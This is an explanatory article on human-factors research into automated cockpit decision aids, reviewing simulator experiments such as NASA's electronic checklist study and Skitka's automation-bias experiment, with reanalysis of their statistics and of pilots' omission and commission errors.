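# Cockpit simulator experiments on automated decision aids, pilot vigilance and error

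## What is an automated decision aid, and what does it change in a pilot's work?

An automated decision aid is a system that detects events, diagnoses them or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. An airliner's cockpit has many, from the alarm for an overheated engine to the computer that works out the route. Since about 1990, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have put pilots and students in flight simulators, made such aids fail at chosen moments, and counted the events participants missed and the wrong actions they took.

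*Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum (Wiener and Curry, 1980), distinguishes automation of control from automation of monitoring. An autopilot takes over control and leaves the pilot to monitor it, while a warning system takes over monitoring and monitors the pilot. A flight deck can have a lot of one kind and little of the other. Warning systems had already multiplied by 1980, from 188 warnings and caution alerts on a Boeing 707 to 455 on a Boeing 747. Pilots in older cockpits therefore had aids too, and newer cockpits differ mostly in how much the aid does after an alarm sounds.

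### An engine fire in two cockpits

In a traditional cockpit, the crew reads separate gauges and works through paper checklists, with little computer monitoring or advice. The newer kind is usually called a "glass cockpit". *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit* (Lee, 1989) uses the term for flight decks with cathode ray tube screens in place of most electromechanical dials, such as those of the Boeing 757 and 767. These flight decks also have a flight management computer and automatic alerting, which matter more to the experiments than the screens do.

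Suppose that sensors around an engine register extreme heat. In both cockpits, a red light comes on and a bell rings, so the crew does not have to discover the heat unaided. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes in a handbook that current aircraft do not rely on crew observation as the main method of fire detection.

In a traditional cockpit, the machine does little more than that. The crew has to work out whether the fire is real, because hot air leaking from the engine or a wiring fault can also trigger the light. The US Navy's *Engineering Review* for the T-45C, a jet trainer, lists rising or falling exhaust temperature, fluctuating engine speed, excessive fuel flow and smoke in the rear-view mirrors as signs to look for. If the light goes out when the pilot pulls back the throttle, and none of these signs is present, the cause may be an air leak. An airliner has no such mirrors,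 but its crew reads the same kinds of gauges. The crew then finds the right page in the quick reference handbook, a booklet of abnormal and emergency procedures, and keeps track of its own place in the list. It also has to work out what else has failed with the engine, such as an electrical generator or a hydraulic pump.

A glass cockpit takes over much of this through the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine parameters and alerts the crew to faults (SKYbrary, *Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS)*). *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works on the Boeing 777. A line of red text appears on a central screen along with the warning light and the sound. The pilot presses a button, and the electronic checklist, a screen version of the paper procedures, opens at the list for that message.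 Each completed item turns from white to green. On the Airbus A320, the steps appear without a button press, in an order of urgency that the manufacturer set in advance. Designers can also have a single "engine failure" message replace the separate messages about generators, pumps and air supply, so that the crew no longer has to infer the engine failure from them.

Some aircraft have a check built into the fire detector. SmartCockpit's *Fire Protection*, which covers a family of regional jets, describes two heat-sensing loops around each engine. Both must detect a fire or overheating before the alarm sounds. If one loop breaks, the system uses the other and a caution message appears on the EICAS screen.

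Pilots enter a route into the flight management computer, which calculates a fuel-efficient path and can steer the aircraft along it. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) lists further functions of these computers, including diagnosing malfunctions and recommending or carrying out decisions. How much of a decision to automate was an open question from the start. Wiener and Curry gave the example of choosing a diversion airport, which depends on weather, runway length, terrain, maintenance facilities and fuel cost. They asked whether the equipment should only compute the alternatives or suggest the best one.

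In both cockpits the crew still has to decide whether to believe the fire message. Berman and colleagues distinguish alerts, which a manufacturer designs to capture the pilot's attention, from cues, which carry information but have no feature that draws attention to it, such as the smell of smoke or a needle at an odd value. To cross-check is to compare the aid's output with independent instruments before acting, which in practice means comparing the alert with the cues. The glass cockpit keeps the cues but makes the alert so much more useful that a hurried crew could read the message, follow the checklist and shut down the engine without checking the exhaust temperature. Researchers later staged a false engine fire for airline pilots to see whether they would do this.

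### Errors and the terms for explaining them

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, sorts the errors that people make with these aids into omissions and commissions.

An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it. One example is the accident to a Northwest Airlines MD-82 at Detroit. According to Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the crew apparently skipped the required check of the aircraft's configuration before takeoff, and the automatic device that should have warned them also failed. Billings suspected that reliance on the device had affected the crew's habits. Incident reports suggested to him that after long periods of dependable service, crews came to rely on such devices as their primary alert, though airlines had installed them as a backup.

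A person makes a commission error by following an aid's wrong directive without checking it, or despite available evidence against it. At Denver in 1976, the stall warning of a Texas International DC-9 went off at about 150 knots, just as the nose was due to lift. Airspeed and pitch were normal, but the crew believed the warning, abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. This fits the definition, though Wiener and Curry, who describe the accident, doubt that the pilots had much choice, since they had a split second to decide and the alternative was to take off in an aircraft that might not fly. In her first experiment, Skitka avoided this kind of ambiguity by telling participants that the gauges were always accurate and the aid sometimes erred, so anyone who followed the aid against a gauge had chosen the less reliable source.

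Automation bias is the proposed explanation for both errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define the term as omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is reading the message instead of searching the instruments. This includes a cause in the definition of the error, but a pilot can also miss an event for other reasons, such as having too much to do or a badly placed gauge. Establishing the bias therefore takes more than a count of errors; it requires at least a comparison with people who face the same events without the aid.

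Automation-induced complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation requires, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. Wiener and Curry quote an airline training manager who saw "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When these pilots went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline doubled their en-route training time. This is one manager's impression, and researchers still dispute whether complacency is a real state of mind or only a label for missed failures.

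Vigilance is sustained watching for rare events. Lee called the glass-cockpit pilot's job "a classic vigilance task" because the pilot watches for deviations that highly reliable computers make very unlikely. He cited a Boeing 747 that lost cabin pressure gradually over 40 minutes. The instruments showed the loss accurately throughout, but no one in the crew noticed.

Most of these experiments measure vigilance indirectly, because attention is not visible. A participant can look at a gauge without taking it in. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) similarly notes that plant operators who keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. So the experimenter stages an event and waits for a response. In Skitka's first experiment, a gauge moved into its red zone and returned to a safe value after 10 seconds if nobody pressed a button. Pressing any button, even the wrong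 one, counted as noticing, so a participant who saw the needle but was too busy to respond was scored the same as one who never looked.

Reliability is the share of events on which the aid is right. Skitka gives her aid's reliability as 94% because it failed to report 6 events out of 100. She gives the accuracy of its directives as 94% too, because it issued 6 wrong ones, so the aid performed correctly on 88 of the 100 events.

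### Why the question arose

By 1980, cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of the flight deck, and airlines had strong reasons to do so. Wiener and Curry reported that more than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to human error, and that a 3% saving in fuel could raise one large American carrier's profits by 23%. They accepted that automation had benefits. Crashes into terrain fell dramatically after Congress mandated the ground proximity warning system, which sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. But they questioned the assumption that automation removes human error, and suspected that cockpits might already be automated beyond the best level.

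Their evidence was a set of accidents. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft spiralled slowly into the ground on a clear night, although its instruments were working and an altitude chime had sounded. Another accident involved a device that automatically adjusts the propeller of a failed engine so that the crew will not shut down the wrong one. A broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was working, and the aircraft crashed fatally in the Pacific.

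From such cases the two authors drew up a list of research questions. Does a person detect failures better as a monitor or as an active controller? When do operators treat an alarm as their main source of information, and when do they check that it is valid? The authors also guessed that a moderately reliable system might be the most insidious, because it seems highly reliable and then fails when the operator is not ready. People expect a bad system to fail and become adept at handling it, and they seldom have to step in when a system is nearly perfect.

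Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known account of this worry, writing mainly about process plants. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the automation. Yet vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. She argued that the operator will not notice if the system has worked acceptably for a long time. Her more serious objection applies even to a perfectly attentive operator. If a computer is given the job because it can decide faster and take more variables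 into account than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly.

It is unclear how well the half-hour limit carries over to a cockpit. Wiener and Curry pointed out that vigilance research deals mainly with perception, such as detecting a light, whereas a pilot's monitoring takes thought. For example, an aircraft 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons to get there. If only 40 remain, no single gauge will show the problem. Wiener and Curry also thought people were better than any machine at noticing some things, such as a colleague behaving strangely. They blamed much of the trouble with monitoring on the number of systems a pilot must watch while doing other work.

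Accident files could not show whether an aid causes errors either, because they include flights on which an aid contributed to an accident but leave out those on which it prevented one. Billings surveyed ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners and found no evidence that flying had become less safe and some evidence that it had become safer, even though accidents involving automation made up a new and preventable class. Testing whether an aid causes errors requires giving it to some people, withholding it from others and showing both groups the same events.

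### Why simulators, and which kind

In a simulator, researchers can safely stage a failure that a pilot might never meet in service, and repeat it at the same point in the flight for every participant.

Part-task simulation reproduces only some flying tasks, on a desktop computer or in a partial cockpit. In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates each used a personal computer with a 14-inch screen divided into four parts. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. The fourth part of the screen showed the aid's messages to those who had one. Each person faced 100 events over eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, which provided enough data for firm statistics. In full-mission simulation, a qualified crew flies a complete flight in a realistic simulator, with radio calls, procedures and a colleague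 in the other seat. This is much closer to the job, but crews are expensive and a believable flight can include only a few failures, so these studies collect few observations.

Neither kind of experiment reproduces the long, uneventful service that is supposed to cause overreliance. The aid in Skitka's experiment went wrong 12 times in about 67 minutes. Bainbridge warned that if a computer's failure rate were raised artificially to keep operators alert, they would stop trusting it. Frequent failures in a short experiment could likewise make participants more suspicious of an aid than airline pilots are of theirs. Students with nothing at stake may instead be less suspicious than pilots. Even realistic simulators may be inaccurate or incomplete. For that reason, Berman and colleagues, who watched training captains fly staged failures in airline simulators, used their observations only to supplement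 the aircraft manuals.

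## Do crews with automated cockpits do worse than crews with traditional ones?

Crews with automated cockpits sometimes do slightly worse in simulator studies, but the studies are too small, or compare too many things at once, to settle the question. In each study, two-person crews flew the same kind of mission with either more or less automation, and researchers compared how well the crews flew, how hard they felt they had worked and what they did when something went wrong.

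Regulators and airlines acted on an assumed answer to this question before there was research on it. *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination* (Thornton, 1992) recounts that a US presidential task force endorsed the two-person airliner cockpit in 1982, presuming that automation could replace the third crew member without adding to the work of the other two.

### The checklist experiment

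Investigators had cited misuse of checklists as a factor in several accidents of the late 1980s, and a computer that keeps track of skipped items seems an obvious remedy. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) reports an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center that compared two such systems with paper. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the experiment in detail, because Segal reused its video recordings to study how pilots communicate without speaking.

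Twenty-four pilots from one large US airline flew as twelve crews, each pilot in their usual role of captain or first officer. The researchers randomly assigned four crews to each checklist and trained everyone for a day before they flew four short legs in California. Air traffic controllers talked to the crews by radio, and an experimenter brought the paperwork to the cockpit. All twelve crews used the same simulator, an advanced twin-engine airliner with five colour touch screens. Since even the crews with paper checklists sat in a glass cockpit, the experiment compares two degrees of automation within a glass cockpit rather than a glass cockpit with a traditional one.

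The paper checklist was a card for normal procedures and a booklet for malfunctions, and one pilot read the items aloud. The manual-sensed version appeared on a touch screen. The pilot touched each item in turn, and only then did the computer check it against the state of the aircraft. If the pilot touched "Flaps 25°" and the flaps were at 25 degrees, the line turned green and the list moved on. Otherwise the line turned amber. In the automatic-sensed version, the computer checked the whole list as soon as the pilot called it up and showed every completed item in green. It could sense about 70% of the items, so most lines could already be green when the pilot first looked. The pilot dealt only with the rest, including items the computer could not sense, such as notifying the cabin.

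The last leg, from San Francisco towards Los Angeles, was designed to lead the crew into an error. Before departure the crew heard that there were birds near the end of the runway. Shortly after takeoff an engine fire warning came on, with a light and a sound, and stopped after nine seconds. Another aircraft reported over the radio that it had hit birds. There was no high temperature or other sign of a fire, but both engines had lost power, and the right one produced very little thrust. The error was to shut down the left engine, which would leave the aircraft with only the weaker one.

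All twelve crews landed safely. An experienced pilot had watched every flight from a spare seat in the cockpit and rated the crews from 1 to 5, and these ratings point the opposite way from the engine shutdowns:

| | Paper | Manual-sensed | Automatic-sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews that shut down an engine | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Rating for communication and decision making | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
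| Rating for workload management | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Rating for checklists, procedures and aircraft handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

One of the three automatic-sensed crews restarted its engine immediately.

### Why a checklist might affect an engine shutdown

Every crew got the same fire warning, so the warning alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, blamed how crews gathered information. In their view, an electronic list encourages crews to check the aircraft's state on the list instead of on the aircraft's own systems, so they look at less evidence before acting. Segal reports that Mosier counted the items of information crews discussed and found that the average fell as the checklist became more automatic. Crews that kept both engines running discussed more about the state of the aircraft.

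This is suggestive, but Mosier did not test the counts rigorously. The causation could also run the other way, because a crew that has already decided has less reason to keep discussing the evidence. However, crews that shut down an engine did a larger share of their talking during the emergency than the others, about 58% compared with 45%. Segal could not tell whether the extra talk led to the shutdown or resulted from it, though the work a shutdown creates would account for some of it.

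Mosier and colleagues also compared performing a procedure from memory with performing it from the checklist. Pilots memorize the opening steps of some emergency procedures so that they can act before finding the right page. The researchers concluded that asking crews to do the steps from memory, like giving them electronic lists, makes the procedure more automatic and discourages them from gathering information. If so, anything that lets a crew get through a procedure quickly would carry the same risk, computerized or not, and a paper list would protect the crew partly by slowing it down. The evidence for this is probably even weaker than the evidence on the checklists. Segal describes no separate memory group, so the comparison was presumably made across the three checklists, which leaves very few crews in each combination.

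### One crew against three

Aviation Today, a trade publication, reported the result as 25% of pilots with paper checklists and 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment, without giving the number of crews. The percentages represent one crew and three crews, respectively. The publication also attributed the experiment to "other researchers" than those who ran the student experiment on automation bias, although Mosier was an author of both.

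Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, shows how easily chance could produce a split like this. Suppose the checklist made no difference, and four of these eight crews would have shut down an engine with either list. There are 70 ways to choose four crews out of eight. In 16 of these, exactly one of the four crews has the paper list, and in one, none do. Another 17 have three or four paper crews. A split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction, therefore has a probability of 34/70, or about 0.49. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below 0.05.

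If the crew that restarted its engine is counted as correct, the split is one against two, which is no evidence of a difference. Including the manual-sensed crews adds slight evidence, since the three counts rise in the predicted order, but an exact test for a trend still gives a probability of about 0.32.

The lack of a significant difference reflects a weakness of the experiment and is little evidence in favour of the checklist. With four crews in each group, only a split of none against four could have passed the 0.05 threshold. Even if the true rates were 25% and 75%, an alarming difference, an experiment of this size would miss it about nine times in ten. With twelve crews per checklist, the same percentages would have been significant (p about 0.04).

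### Why the observer disagreed

The observer's ratings are not much stronger evidence. Over the whole flight, Segal found a borderline advantage for the automatic-sensed crews over the paper crews. For the emergency alone, that advantage was no longer significant, and the manual-sensed crews received the worst ratings. The observer could also see which checklist each crew had. Two former airline captains later rated the video recordings independently, but Segal discarded their scores because they gave almost everyone a 3 out of 5 and did not agree with each other.

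Oddly, the observer gave higher overall ratings to crews that talked less, with a correlation of about -0.63 between rate of talk and rating. If discussing the evidence kept crews from shutting down the wrong engine, an observer who favoured quiet crews would have been rewarding the wrong behaviour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the three groups talked at about the same rate, but the pattern does suggest that a crew can look calm and well coordinated while making a serious mistake. The shutdown seems a more meaningful outcome than the rating because it could have led to the loss of the aircraft, though it gives only one yes-or-no result per crew.

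Crews with the automatic-sensed list finished the checklist that follows engine start faster than either of the other groups. Segal treated two flights from each crew as independent, which overstates the certainty of this result, but the result is expected because the computer had already ticked off most of the items.

Crews with either electronic checklist spent a larger share of the flight than paper-checklist crews on the actions that Segal counted, such as touching the checklist screen, pointing at it or looking across at a colleague's. Part of this gap arises because paper crews had no on-screen checklist to touch. The automatic-sensed crews were not significantly less busy with these actions than the manual-sensed ones, although the computer dealt with most of their items. Segal attributed this to the work of managing the display, such as calling up pages and going through menus.

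When one pilot touches a screen, the other can see it. In nine of the twelve crews, a touch by one pilot led to a glance from the other more often than chance would predict. When the flying pilot looked at the other pilot's checklist display, the other pilot was using it 72% of the time with the automatic-sensed list and 60% with the manual-sensed one, but only 12.5% with paper. Such glances could help one pilot catch the other's mistakes, but Segal could not show that they did because the performance ratings were so poor.

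The crews' unfamiliarity with the electronic checklists may also have affected the results. The paper list followed a standard airline format, but the electronic lists were new designs that the crews had one day to learn. Crews with years of practice might use them better, or they might come to trust them more and check even less. The experiment does not show which would happen. The question also matters for current designs, because *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) applies checklist automation to malfunctions, where the NASA crews went wrong.

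### An old cockpit and a new one on the same family of aircraft

*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (Kanki, Gregorich and colleagues, 1991) compared two whole cockpits, the traditional one in the DC-9-30 and the glass one in the MD-88, a later derivative in the same aircraft family. The team included Wiener and Curry, who wrote the 1980 memorandum.

Volunteer airline pilots flew a mission in the simulator for one of these aircraft as line-oriented flight training, a kind of full-mission simulation. The researchers used evaluations of the flight, the severity of the crew's errors, the pilots' ratings of their own workload, and attitude questionnaires.

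The differences were generally small, and any that appeared favoured the traditional DC-9. Crews in the automated MD-88 did not do better on any criterion, and they rated their workload higher. Neither the severity of errors nor the crews' attitudes differed significantly.

Several results in the same direction add only limited support, because they all come from the same flights. If one group contained a few stronger crews, it would tend to come out ahead on most of the criteria. The groups may well have differed, since seniority and pilots' preferences affect who flies which aircraft. The MD-88 was also the newer aircraft, and its crews had probably had less time to get used to it. Any of these factors could produce a small difference between the groups or hide a larger one.

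The study is better evidence against the hope that automation would make crews perform better and work less. The MD-88's equipment was supposed to do this, but it does not seem to have done so on this mission. Wiener's explanation, as Segal summarises it, is that automated equipment reduces manual tasks but adds monitoring and mental work. An MD-88 pilot has to program the computer and then keep track of what it is doing. The extra handling that Segal saw with the electronic checklists is a small example of the same effect.

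But a single simulated trip does not measure some of the benefits airlines bought the equipment for, such as fuel saved over a year or protection from rare dangers that did not come up on the mission. An automated cockpit could be slightly harder to work in and still be safer over millions of flights.

### Crews with and without an autopilot

Thornton had each of 24 two-person crews fly a simulated mission both with and without an autopilot, which avoided the problem of comparing two fleets. Some crews flew in wind and turbulence, and the rest in easier conditions. She measured how far they strayed from their course, altitude and schedule, how well they solved a problem during the mission, and how much workload they reported. Trained raters scored their coordination.

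Unlike the MD-88 pilots, crews reported less workload with the autopilot, perhaps because an autopilot that holds a course is much simpler than a complete glass cockpit. But only one of the three measures of flying improved, and in wind and turbulence the crews solved the problem less well with the autopilot than without it.

This last result fits poorly with a common argument for automation, that a pilot who does not have to steer has more attention left for decisions. That attention should be most useful in bad weather. The crews may have used it to watch how the autopilot coped with the turbulence, or they may have relaxed and engaged less with the mission as a whole. The result does not show which. Thornton also made many comparisons, covering seven aspects of crew coordination as well as flying, workload and problem solving, so this one unfavourable finding would need repeating before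 anyone relied on it.

Thornton varied whether the crew had an autopilot, not whether the autopilot failed. Any harm in her experiment therefore came from having the automation at all rather than from following a false message, and a warning to distrust the equipment would not obviously prevent it.

Thornton's results also support advice she cites from the psychologist Christopher Wickens. He thought it inappropriate to ask whether automated flying is better than manual flying in general, because some studies support each answer. He and his colleagues recommended looking at which factors automation interacts with. In Thornton's experiment, automation impaired problem solving when the flying was difficult, and averaging over both kinds of weather would have obscured this effect.

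### What accident records can add

Accident records provide evidence from real flights. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) reviews two decades of commercial accidents to evaluate how well electronic checklists might prevent them. In some of these accidents, the crew skipped a whole checklist or left out an item, as the crew at Detroit apparently did. An electronic checklist reduces or eliminates several errors of this kind. This benefit is plausible, and the NASA experiment gives no reason to doubt it, since its most worrying result concerned a decision rather than a skipped item.

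Boorman worked for Boeing, which sells airliners with electronic checklists and so had an interest in the answer. The method is also biased, whoever uses it, because an analyst can use old accidents to estimate how many errors a new aid would remove, but not how many it would add. The analyst can read the report of an accident in an aircraft with paper checklists, find the item the crew missed, and judge that a computer would have caught it. But the report cannot include a mistake that the crew would have made only with an electronic checklist, such as shutting down a working engine because the procedure went by too quickly for anyone to check the gauges.

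## Do people miss more when an automated aid is watching for them?

In a part-task simulation with 80 undergraduates, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. The aided students still gave more correct responses overall, because the aid was right most of the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published this experiment, the best known on the question, in 1999.

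### What the students had to do

The students had three tasks. Following a moving circle with the joystick took the most attention because it was continuous. The students also passed red or blue triangles, called waypoints, on a map and had to press the button for each triangle's colour, which stood in for radioing the aircraft's position. The third task was to monitor four gauges, whose pointers moved constantly but seldom entered the red zones. Students were supposed to press a gauge's own button if its pointer entered the red zone, or a single reset button if three pointers did so together.

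Half of the students also had the aid, which announced events and gave instructions at the top left of the screen. Everyone had two five-minute practice runs with feedback before the eight trials.

Of the 100 events, 56 involved one gauge, 22 involved three gauges and 22 were waypoints. The aid failed silently on six events, two of each type. It gave wrong directives on six more, also two of each type, and the gauges or the map contradicted these directives.

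All 40 aided students remembered afterwards that the gauges were always accurate, as Skitka had told them. Three said that the aid was 100% reliable, though they also estimated that it had sometimes failed. So almost nobody was confused about which source to believe. The aid also took no information away, so a student could have watched the gauges as if there were no aid and used its messages only as a reminder.

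### Missed events and wrong actions

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and the unaided students missed 0.18. For the unaided students these six events were like all the others, because they never received an announcement of anything. Skitka's test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.9 events for the difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (The test as printed implies that only 64 students entered this comparison. Its other figures fit the 79 students in her other comparisons, so the smaller number is probably a misprint.)

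Pressing any button counted as noticing an event, so a miss here means the student pressed nothing. The aided students may have handled fewer of the six events correctly than they noticed.

The discussion and abstract of Skitka's report both wrongly give the aided students "65% accuracy" on the unannounced events. The students missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events, so they responded to 59% of them. The 65% matches the share of wrong directives that students followed, and probably ended up in the wrong sentence. Aviation Today reported error rates of 41% for missed events and 65% for following wrong directives, which agrees with the averages.

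The 39 aided students in the analysis followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the gauges contradicted them. Nine students followed all six and another nine followed five, while ten followed two or fewer, including one who followed none. It is unclear from these counts whether the students who obeyed had failed to look at the gauges or had looked and believed the aid anyway. Later experiments tried to find out.

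### Whether the aid was worth having

Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. Skitka at one point describes this as a modest improvement on the events where the aid worked, but the two figures cover all 100 events. Where the aid worked, it helped more than that:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
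|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. The overall benefit is much less certain than the harm on unannounced events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.4 correct responses, so the true benefit could be very small.

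Skitka points out that the aided students, who scored 88.67, performed almost exactly at the level of the aid, which was right on 88 events out of 100. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the students simply obeyed the aid. A perfectly obedient student would get all 88 ordinary events right and all 12 failures wrong. The real students got about five ordinary events wrong despite being told what to do, but handled almost six of the failures correctly.

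Much of the aid's benefit may have come from helping students choose the right button. Unaided students responded in some way to 97% of the six events the aid would not have announced, but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events. If those six were typical, unaided students noticed nearly every event but often pressed the wrong button, which a message naming the right one would prevent. The six may not have been typical, because only two of them involved a single gauge, compared with well over half of the ordinary events, and one pointer in the red may be easier to overlook than three.

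The averages also allow a calculation that Skitka did not make, of how unreliable the aid could become before it was no longer worth having. On an ordinary event, the aid added 11.18/88, or about 0.127, correct responses. On an event where it failed, it cost 6.19/12, or about 0.516. If the aid fails on a share *f* of events, it increases the total number of correct responses only while

0.127 × (1 − *f*) > 0.516 × *f*

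which is true when *f* is below about 20%. The aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events, so it passed this test. But the test treats every event as equally important. With 12 failures in 100, the aid stops being worthwhile if the events on which it fails matter more than 11.18/6.19, or about 1.8, times as much as ordinary ones.

The aid's failures may have lost students fewer than 6.19 correct responses. Skitka's figures imply that the unaided students scored perfectly on the six events with wrong directives, presumably because they had no directive to follow wrongly. If they had scored 82% on all 12 failure events, as they did on ordinary ones, the loss would fall to about 4.2. The aid would then be worth having until it failed on about 27% of events, or until its failures mattered about 2.7 times as much as ordinary events. This estimate is generous to the aid, because it keeps the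 lenient scoring for the aided students and removes it for the others.

A bigger problem is that both versions assume students would miss 41% of unannounced events and follow 65% of wrong directives however often the aid failed, which is unlikely. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore automated advice. Students with a very bad aid would probably learn to ignore it, so each failure would do less harm, but they would also lose the benefit of its correct messages. The same paper cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person with an aid may outperform the person alone only if the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. A low rate is hard to achieve when hazards are rare, because a designer who also wants few missed hazards has to accept more false alarms.

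With a more reliable aid, the error could be in the opposite direction, since people may check the aid less. Suppose that, in the worst case, people mishandle every failure but benefit from correct messages as much as the students did. If the aid fails once in 100 events, it still does more good than harm unless a failure event matters about 13 times as much as an ordinary one. If it fails once in 1,000 events, the failure must matter about 127 times as much. A very reliable aid will therefore nearly always increase the number of correct responses, but whether it is worth having depends on what it fails to detect. A missed engine fire could easily matter more than 127 times as much as a late position report.

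The aid brought no other measurable benefit. Aided students did not track the moving circle significantly better than unaided students, although they had help with everything else on the screen. The two groups found the experiment equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. But the effort questions asked whether students had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster, so a student who had stopped checking the gauges could still have truthfully said yes.

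### What the students thought of the aid

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overconfidence in it is unlikely to explain their errors. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were about 94%. Some of this gap may come from students counting missed events and wrong directives together, which would make the right answer 88%. Either way, they knew that the aid failed fairly often, and they still depended on it.

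Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe a similar result from breast cancer screening. A computer aid that marked suspicious areas on X-ray images led some clinicians to make more errors on some cases, even though users said they mistrusted it. Evidently, people who distrust an aid in general may still not check it on a particular occasion.

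People might also depend on an aid deliberately. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators know their aids are unreliable but use them anyway to save mental effort for other tasks, especially when they are busy. Operators would then be knowingly accepting that they will miss some events. The students had a tracking task to save effort for, but any effort they saved did not visibly improve their tracking, so this experiment gives the explanation little support. It doesn't rule it out, because tracking is a noisy measure and some students may simply have wanted to work less.

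Skitka also correlated the aided students' errors with their answers to the questionnaire. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

| Answer on the questionnaire | Unannounced events missed | Wrong directives followed |
|---|---|---|
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
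| Estimated share of wrong directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka writes the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the results somewhat contradictory. She seems to have read the estimates of failure as estimates of reliability. With the signs as printed, the results agree, because students with a better opinion of the aid made more errors on every measure.

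The students answered these questions after the trials, however, so their errors may have influenced their answers. A student who followed a wrong directive without looking at the gauges wouldn't have learned that it was wrong, and would probably give a lower estimate of how often the aid errs than a student who caught it. This could produce the negative correlations even if the students' initial opinions of the aid had no effect on their behaviour.

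The result on responsibility has the same weakness. The questionnaire asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the waypoints. Anyone who had stopped watching the gauges would agree, simply because that described what they had done. The measured correlation was 0.66, but with 39 students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.81.

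Skitka nevertheless takes the idea of shared responsibility seriously. She told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. The article compares relying on a computer to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. A student who treats the aid as a teammate whose job is to watch the gauges may see no need to watch them too.

There is better evidence that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer errors, much like the students who thought well of Skitka's aid. The experiment tested wrong suggestions, not silent failures, but a student steering with a joystick also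 needs extra effort to check four gauges, and the aid makes that effort seem optional.

### What the unaided group proves

Unaided students from the same pool, using the same screen and joystick, responded to 97% of the same events, so hard-to-read gauges or boredom cannot explain why students with the aid missed 41%. Something about having the aid made people miss events they could easily have noticed.

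Many experiments on automated advice cannot show whether people miss more when an aid is watching for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, found that people followed wrong advice from a decision support system 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. It could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to correct information before they saw the experimental treatment. Both rates of following wrong advice are far below the students' 65%, so nobody should treat 65% as a general rate.

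Skitka concludes that automation bias is "unique to automated decision making contexts". Her experiment can't show this, because it compared students who received announcements from the aid with students who received none, and no group received the same announcements from a person. A human lookout who called out most of the events might have made the students just as inattentive. Skitka cites evidence for this in the same report. In Harkins and Szymanski (1989), people watching for brief flashes on a computer screen made more than twice as many errors in three-person groups as they did alone. Sharing a watch with anyone may be enough to make people watch less. This possibility hardly matters to an airline deciding whether to install an aid, but it is a reason to doubt explanations that blame some special authority of computers.

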